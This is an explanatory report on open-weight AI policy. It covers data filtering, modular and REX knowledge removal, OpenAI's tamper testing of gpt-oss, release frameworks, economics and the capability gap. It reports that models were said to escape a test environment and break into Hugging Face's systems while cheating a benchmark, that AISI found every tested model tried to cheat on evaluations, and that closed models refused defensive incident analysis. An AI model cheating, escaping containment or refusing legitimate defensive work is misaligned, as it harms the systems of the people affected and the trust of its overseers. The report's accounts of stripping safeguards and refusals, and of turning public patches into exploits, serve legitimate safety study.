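- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They answered well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, helped with this. But no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.
- Filtering doesn't seem to work for bad behaviour such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. The researchers suspect that this is because such behaviour, unlike making a pathogen, requires no precise knowledge.
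- Adding false information about biological threats to the training data did not help. It often raised the models' test scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

The first failure may matter less than it seems, because a person with the right paper could read it without the model's help. Human experts are also better than novices at finding and using technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say nobody has directly tested this in large models.

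OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Once both had stopped refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a model can learn a lot from half of a very large collection. But the OpenAI result suggests that removing a lot of data doesn't guarantee that filtering has worked.

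### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers and security teams as well as from attackers. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but would have to pay for training twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from a single training run. The work came from the research company AE Studio and Anthropic.

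One method adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, text about virology always changed the virology module but changed the rest of the model only half the time. The modules for other subjects stayed off. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ended up in the virology module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

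To measure what was left, the researchers compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it performs only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

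The first experiments used children's stories. Models kept a ratio of 0.95 on the topics they were meant to retain, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On one deleted topic, the ratio fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. Later experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on real texts about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and on code in a rare programming language. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training.

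The modules did better than filtering when only half of the training data had labels. The ratio for deleted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. With filtering, the model still trains on unlabelled virology papers, but modules that have already specialised in virology seem to absorb much of the knowledge in those papers. This could be very useful, because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

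A ratio of 0.60 is still far from complete ignorance. The researchers think much of it reflects general language skill, which would explain why the ratio fell as model size rose from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the biggest model they tested. They also tried only about 500,000 tokens of hostile fine-tuning, roughly 600 times less than in the *Deep Ignorance* study. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Dario Amodei nevertheless mentioned the work in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights as a possible way to make them safer.

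A developer has to plan for these modules before training begins. In October 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a method for models that already exist, called REX, which works on models that route each token to a few experts, as Kimi K3 does. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe the process:

1. They found the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text relied on most, compared with ordinary text, and added copies of them to the model.
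2. They trained the model further so that dangerous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the original ones.
3. They deleted the new experts and used an older unlearning method, RMU, to clean up what was left.
4. They put the new experts back, trained the whole model on ordinary instructions, and deleted them again before delivery.

The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. It compares REX with RMU alone, before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning.

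| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX clearly did better, but the new experts were attached during the fine-tuning, so they absorbed much of the dangerous knowledge that would otherwise have returned. An attacker who downloads the finished model won't have those experts. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can finish training a model without bringing back most of what it plans to remove, but not how well the published model would withstand hostile fine-tuning.

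REX also depended heavily on the clean-up in some cases. On Intern-S2, deleting the new experts alone lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. Fine-tuning easily undoes RMU, which may be why Intern-S2 recovered more of the knowledge than the other two models.

The method also lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2% before the final training. Most of the loss was in biology and health, so doctors and biologists with legitimate questions would be the most likely to notice it.

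### Testing a deliberately worsened model

These defences don't measure how dangerous a model would become if a skilled attacker got past them. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of danger, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

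Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either version.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

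Training the model for cyberattacks made little difference. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. OpenAI judged the added risk small and released the weights.

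This was a much better test than asking the unmodified model harmful questions and counting its refusals. The researchers did not give the competing open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. On the other hand, their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

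The result also applies only to the training methods available at the time of the test. Someone may find a better way to train gpt-oss in 2027, when OpenAI will be unable to withdraw the weights. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test each year and act on the results. Wallace and colleagues raised the related problem that successive releases could each add only a little risk but together make open models very dangerous.

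OpenAI let outsiders review its methods, within limits. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, each of which had to be achievable in 14 working days. OpenAI said it adopted nine, but METR counted eight as implemented and the ninth as partly addressed. The ninth was important because it asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came.

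METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, although METR says its conclusions did not change. METR also pointed out that the review's assumptions left out the possibility that a well-funded biology company might make major improvements to the model for its own purposes and then publish the new weights.

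### What researchers have not solved

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by late 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular model families released that year. Six mentioned filtering training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with tests of a tampered version. None mentioned training to resist tampering, releasing the model in stages or tracing its later versions. Developers may have done some of this without reporting it.

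The same paper sets out 16 unsolved technical problems. The authors accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic goal is to make this expensive. They divide the problems into five areas:

- **Training data.** Researchers don't know which harms filtering can prevent, especially when dangerous and useful skills overlap, as they do in cybersecurity. They also need filters that work for many languages, for images and for much larger models. And they cannot yet predict when a model will work out something dangerous from harmless text.
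- **Resistance to tampering.** No method reliably removes knowledge from a trained model. Researchers also can't dependably replace it with false beliefs without side effects, or stop a model from using dangerous information that it looks up.
- **Testing.** No standard set of tests covers all the ways people can alter a model. It is unclear which alterations give a fair estimate of the worst case, which attacks and defences deserve the most attention, or how to test thousands of models at a reasonable cost.
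- **Staged release.** A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part. The constant communication between the two parts also makes the model slow. Tying a model to particular chips or running it in encrypted form might help in a few cases, but current encryption methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters.
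- **Tracing.** Developers can hide a mark in a model's weights, but fine-tuning or compression may erase it. Working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of comparisons. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model is too expensive for large models.

Some of these problems may have no good solution. For example, perhaps no training method can completely remove knowledge once a model has learned it. Private developers also have limited reason to look for solutions, since safeguards cost them money and mostly protect other people.

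### What the November 2026 framework asks of developers

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their voluntary framework in November 2026 for developers whose open-weight models come close to the best closed ones. Although Z.AI has a commercial interest in continuing to publish weights, the framework recommends treating open-weight models more strictly than closed ones. It advises developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model, because more people will be able to alter it and nobody can supervise them all.

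Before training, they want developers to filter the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. This added danger tends to grow with model size. Before release, developers should test versions they have deliberately tampered with, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with tools people already have. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they make an important change, such as connecting the model to new tools.

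Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights if the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards. A yellow model should have a restricted or gradual release, perhaps through an API or only to approved researchers. The developer should suspend the release of a red model and reassess.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can offer it to the public and manage a moderate risk with identity checks, filters and monitoring. Those measures stop working once the weights are published, so the developer has to restrict access to the weights instead. A yellow model is therefore not really an open-weight model until its developer has good reason to think full release is safe.

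The paper recommends that developers watch for altered versions after release, share reports of incidents and support ways of tracing models. It calls for hosting sites to take on some of the identity checks and monitoring that developers can no longer do. It also recommends checking from time to time whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves the most important decision to the developer's judgement. It takes its danger limits from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but does not specify how much lower they should be for open weights. Developers are supposed to weigh a model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences together, without a separate test for each, so two careful companies could easily put the same model in different zones.

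Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then offered it more widely and through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the company time to find problems while it could still fix them for everyone, which it could no longer do once the weights were public.

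## The case for open weights

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, so the benefits have to justify a permanent loss of control. Supporters usually claim that open weights make AI cheaper and easier to get, free customers from depending on one supplier, let outsiders study the models, help people defend against attacks, and stop a few companies or governments from holding all the power. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

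### The letter of 24 July 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July asking the administration not to restrict open weights. The original signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

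The signatories made all five arguments. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They opposed prohibition because they thought defenders need models about as capable as attackers' models. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and address theft from closed models through targeted laws.

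OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic did not at first sign the letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta supporting open-weight AI. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain the most from a crackdown. But OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google joined the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Amazon, in *Open letters about AI development*. A day later, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total at more than 270. Anthropic published its own reply instead of signing.

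Many of the signatories stood to gain. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic want to rely less on them. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits when they get cheaper. OpenAI had recently been required to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and may have worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer.

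Academics also have an interest in open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls them a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own at Cornell. He also works for Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite commercial interest. Since there are interests on both sides, knowing who benefits does little to settle whether weights should be open.

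### Wider access and lower cost

Any company with enough computers can offer a published model, so hosts compete and the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated how much customers could save, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there, although they cost about six times as much as open ones.

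The difference in quality between open and closed models was fairly small. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that open models averaged about 90% of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks.

Nagle and Yue looked for cases where customers chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. They calculated what those customers would have paid for the open model. Switching would have cut average prices by over 70%, which in an estimated $35.1 billion market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

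Customers could have saved this money, but most did not. When Nagle and Yue reversed the calculation and moved existing users of open models to closed ones, they valued the benefit those users were already getting at between $350 million and $1.23 billion. The larger estimate, of possible savings, also leaves out the cost of switching and extrapolates from OpenRouter, which has just under 1% of the market. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in its data. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

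Customers have since moved to open models in large numbers. Open weights handled 31% of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Figures from Vercel, a web company that also passes requests on to many models, show the open-weight share rising from 11% in April 2026 to 56% in August (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*). Larger businesses have followed more slowly. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites figures from the data company Databricks showing a rise from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

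| Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not reported |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |

Open models take a much smaller share of spending partly because they are cheaper and partly because people use them for different work. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that customers tended to choose closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. AI agents, which reread the same material many times, now account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. A model's share of tokens can therefore exaggerate its importance.

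Open weights may also save money for people who never use them. A Mozilla report found that the price of performance similar to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years, according to Business Standard (2026). Mozilla gave much of the credit to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced competitors to respond. That is plausible, but better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of open weights.

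A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the cost of running several models through the same tests. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, against $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 produced about twice as many tokens as the typical model, which offset part of its lower price per token. The cheapest model in the comparison was xAI's closed Grok 4.5, at $640, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $712.

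Companies that run a model themselves also have to pay for computers, engineers and testing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, warns that a cheap model can raise the total cost if it produces more false leads for people to check.

Open weights have clearly lowered costs for many customers, especially those with a lot of routine work. Their effect on the wider economy is much less certain. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted in February that few studies had looked at it specifically.

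### Competition and freedom from a single supplier

A company that runs published weights on its own computers can keep the same model for as long as it likes. Customers of a closed model can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's did in June 2026 when a US government order took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. A good open model also helps customers who stay with a closed supplier, because they can threaten to leave. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

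Competition has not shrunk the closed developers' business. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. The number of tokens they handled still grew nearly fortyfold over that period, because the whole market grew even faster. He concludes that open weights move profits from some companies to others but don't eliminate profits.

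Other developers of open models may be most at risk. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of Kimi K3, shares in Z.AI fell 35.1% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17.1%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5.0% and 1.8%. Other news also moved markets that week, and the futures may trade too thinly to be reliable. Still, Taboga's explanation makes sense: a company that sells little besides its model is more vulnerable to a strong new competitor than one with many products and loyal customers. In the long run, such competition could leave fewer independent developers.

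The signatories also promised that open weights would keep customers from getting locked in to one provider. This is true of the model, but a product also includes the software that connects the model to a customer's files, stores past conversations and controls what the model may do. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer and a supporter of open weights, argues that power is moving to this software. He compares AI customers to farmers who own their tractors but need the manufacturer's permission to use the software inside. He advises developers to store their own records in a portable form and keep a second model ready.

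The licences of some "open" models also limit competition. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, which gives Moonshot some influence over who may compete with it.

### Outside research and inspection

As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers that researchers can examine for clues about how the model reaches an answer. An ordinary API does not reveal these numbers. With published weights, researchers can read them, alter them and see how the output changes. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, even if the developer has stopped offering it.

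*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that developers of closed models generally disclose too little for reliable scientific comparisons. Open models can be expensive to run, but the paper points to two shared facilities, one in the United States and one in Europe, that give researchers free access to the internal workings of widely used models.

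Access to model weights has already made important safety research possible. Researchers needed the weights to test defences against tampering and to try removing dangerous knowledge from finished models. Much of this work concerns dangers that open weights create, so it is somewhat weaker evidence for publishing more of them. But the work also helps closed developers, because someone who stole their weights could tamper with them to remove the safeguards.

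Outsiders can learn some things about a model without its weights. Forlini reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. Testers can discover such cheating by watching what a model does. A developer can also give selected researchers deeper access, but it may then want a say over what they publish. OpenAI, for example, reviewed METR's report on gpt-oss before METR released it. Once weights are public, anyone can study them without asking the developer's permission.

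In the July letter, the signatories claimed that open weights help a wide community find weaknesses and build better safeguards. Research supports the claim about finding weaknesses well, but the claim about safeguards is weaker, because outside researchers have found many ways to break safeguards and no reliable way to stop a determined person from removing them.

### Why weights alone allow only partial inspection

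James Landay, who leads Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, agrees with the signatories that openness is valuable but thinks they ask for too little of it. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he said that people can download an open-weight model and run it privately but can't see how its developer built it or what data it was trained on. He calls this "open distribution" rather than an open model.

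Landay gives examples of research that can't be done with the weights alone. Without the training data, researchers can't work out how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different populations. They also can't test new designs at the scale where new kinds of behaviour appear. He wants developers to also release their code and tools, and either the training data or a detailed account of it that others can check.

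The *Deep Ignorance* study illustrates his point. The researchers could not have tested data filtering by studying the weights of a finished model, so they had to train their own.

Landay's argument has limits. Researchers have learned a lot from weights without the data behind them, including how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Even with complete data and code, most universities lack the computers to test new designs at full scale. Landay also points out that the main design ideas behind modern AI came from published research. That is a good reason for companies to publish their methods, but they could do so while keeping their weights private.

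His solution is for universities to build leading AI systems themselves. Artzi raises the problem of who would pay. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model also takes expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

### Better defence through wide availability

The best evidence for this argument comes from an attack on Hugging Face, one of the original signatories. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack records, but commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, Axios reported. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

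Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send private code or attack records to another company. Open models also seem capable enough for at least some of this work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that open models matched the strongest closed models on one security benchmark if they had enough turns to finish. GLM-5.3-flash did so for less than a tenth of the cost. The benchmark has only 50 tasks and each result came from one attempt per task, so small differences between models mean little.

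Refusals caused Hugging Face's problem, and a developer can reduce them without publishing weights. It could approve trusted defenders in advance and give them a less restricted model, much as Anthropic shared Mythos with selected partners. But that only helps organisations that already have approval when an attack begins, whereas Hugging Face could use an open model straight away.

Attackers can also use it straight away, and no company will check who they are. The signatories answered by comparing open weights to open-source software, which they think has shown that transparency can be safer than secrecy. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and fix it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

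The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model they can run without anyone's permission, but not that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Anthropic disputes that broader claim, and the signatories offered no measurements to support it.

### Less power in the hands of a few

If only a few companies have the best models, those companies decide who may use them and at what price. They also influence the values built into tools that more and more people use to work and think. Landay worries about this, and about governments using access to closed models for leverage in trade disputes. He sees the June order against Anthropic as an early example, because it cut off people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

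Open weights limit the power of both the developer and its government, because neither can switch off a copy that is already running on someone else's computers. This matters especially to countries without a leading AI company. Mark Surman of Mozilla argued in Fortune (2026) that open-source AI lets governments and companies own the systems they build on. A health ministry, for example, could adapt a downloaded model to its own language and keep using it during a dispute with Washington or Beijing.

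But a country that downloads a model still depends on someone to make the next one. In August 2026 the two most powerful open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, were both Chinese, according to Stanford HAI. Landay warns that if openness only means being able to download a file, power could be just as concentrated, only in a different country.

### What happens when a sponsor stops

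Companies that sponsor open weights can change course quickly. After releasing Llama 2 in 2023, Meta was as closely associated with open weights as any company. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses without publishing the weights, a paper on the model's design or an account of its training. Less than four months later, Meta was one of the first companies to sign the July letter, so supporting other people's right to publish weights evidently does not commit a company to publishing its own.

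*What "Open-Weight AI" Means* argues that the open-weight field had become large enough to absorb the loss, since Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, Mistral and Z.AI were still publishing strong models. That seems right for most users in 2026, who had plenty of alternatives and could keep using any copies of Llama they had. But an old copy doesn't improve or gain knowledge of new events by itself, so a country or company that relies on open weights needs someone to keep publishing new ones.

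The economics make that uncertain. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what companies gain from being more open. It found that short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so a company must expect some longer-term advantage. Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of the world's AI use but 4% of the revenue.

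A sponsor's reasons for publishing are therefore a clue to how long it will continue. Nvidia has been the strongest contributor among the big technology companies, according to Hugging Face (2026). It can afford to give models away as long as they help it sell chips. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy is probably behind much of China's open-model development, though he admits outsiders can't tell how much state support the companies receive. Either motive could last for years, but users have no control over it.

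The best protection against losing funding for open models is to have several sponsors with different motives, because they are unlikely to all stop at once. This protection is weaker for the most capable models, because fewer companies can afford to make them. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that closed models will pull ahead in areas such as law and healthcare, where much of the useful training material is not on the public web.

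### Whether published weights spread power

Publishing weights spreads control over existing models quite widely. Running the largest ones requires at least one specialised server, which most individuals can't afford but many companies, universities and governments can. Everyone else can use smaller models or choose among companies that host models. OpenRouter counted 131 companies providing models through its platform in 2026, up from 78.

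Far fewer organisations can train a leading model. Taboga cites estimates that the computing alone cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek reported spending much less, about $5.6 million on the model underlying R1 and another $294,000 on a later stage of training. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research, and other analysts have questioned them. Even if they are accurate, a company would need the right staff and many chips to repeat the work.

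Downloading weights doesn't close this gap. Microsoft had OpenAI's weights for years before it trained a competitive reasoning model of its own. Fine-tuning lets many more people adapt a model to their needs, but they still start from whatever the original developer chose to build.

Some of the power also passes to the companies that supply the computers. The growth in open models after DeepSeek R1 did not reduce demand for AI chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Its chips run both open and closed models, so a customer that leaves OpenAI for an open model may still rent them from Microsoft or Amazon.

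Publishing weights spreads power mainly among organisations that can already afford computers and engineers. The signatories of the July letter seem to recognise this, because they also asked the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

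## The safety case against publishing the most capable weights

A university that downloads an open-weight model gets the same file as a criminal gang. A criminal can't do much extra harm with most models, so the safety case concerns only the most capable ones, which might help someone break into thousands of computers or make a dangerous virus.

### The argument and its critics

The case against publishing a model's weights combines four claims:

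- The model has abilities that could help people cause mass harm.
- After publication, others can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.
- Attackers would gain more from free access to the model than defenders would.
- Attackers could not get equally good help from something that already exists.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weighed such risks against the benefits and looked for other ways to achieve the aims of open source. At the time, the question mostly concerned future models.

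Critics reject different parts of the argument. Almost nobody disputes that publication is permanent. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter conceded this, but they deny that attackers gain more than defenders, because they think defenders need models about as good as the attackers' own. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that current models' hacking abilities are enough for a disaster. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, questioned whether anyone had shown that open models add much to the dangers of existing technology.

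### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm with the tools already available

Expected harm depends on how many people try to do damage, how often they succeed and how bad the results are. A model could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed if it lets a novice do the work of a trained expert, but it adds almost nothing if it only repeats advice from a library book.

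The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, mentions closed models and older technologies as possible baselines. A new open model might be far more useful to a criminal than a search engine but no more useful than a closed chatbot. The comparison with a closed model is fair only if that model's safeguards are running, since that is the version a criminal would have to use.

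An experiment by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the six steps the proceedings list for estimating marginal risk. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

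| Step | Applied to the Firefox experiment |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal builds a web page that steals files from anyone who visits it in Firefox |
| Assess the existing risk | Skilled hackers could already study a fix and work out which flaw it repairs |
| Assess the existing defences | Firefox can update itself once Mozilla, its developer, ships the fix |
| Estimate what the release adds | The attack now costs about $1,000 and probably takes less skill |
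| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla could ship fixes sooner after publishing them |
| State what is uncertain | Nobody knows how many more criminals would try, or how many people would visit the page |

The release clearly adds some risk here, but estimating how much would require knowing what human hackers charge for the same work. Lambert also points out that finding the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is only one stage of a real attack.

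In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Stronger models can change that judgement. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next is measured, so several small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders have some time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That time is the capability gap.

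Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

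Epoch AI published that estimate on 29 May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so open models were not catching up on this measure.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released.

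The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured it | What they compared | Date | Gap |
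|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
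| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The public questions may have been in the models' training data, so the private test probably better measures how they handle unfamiliar work.

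Most of these comparisons also start from the day a closed model came out. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The closed laboratories' lead is therefore probably longer than the table shows, but the extra time helps only defenders who get early access.

Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. An attacker can then run such a model on their own computer and no longer needs a hosting provider.

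### Tests of hacking ability

In its July 2026 study, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest required ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

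AISI also tested longer attacks on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network, which has about 20 machines, and has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long task.

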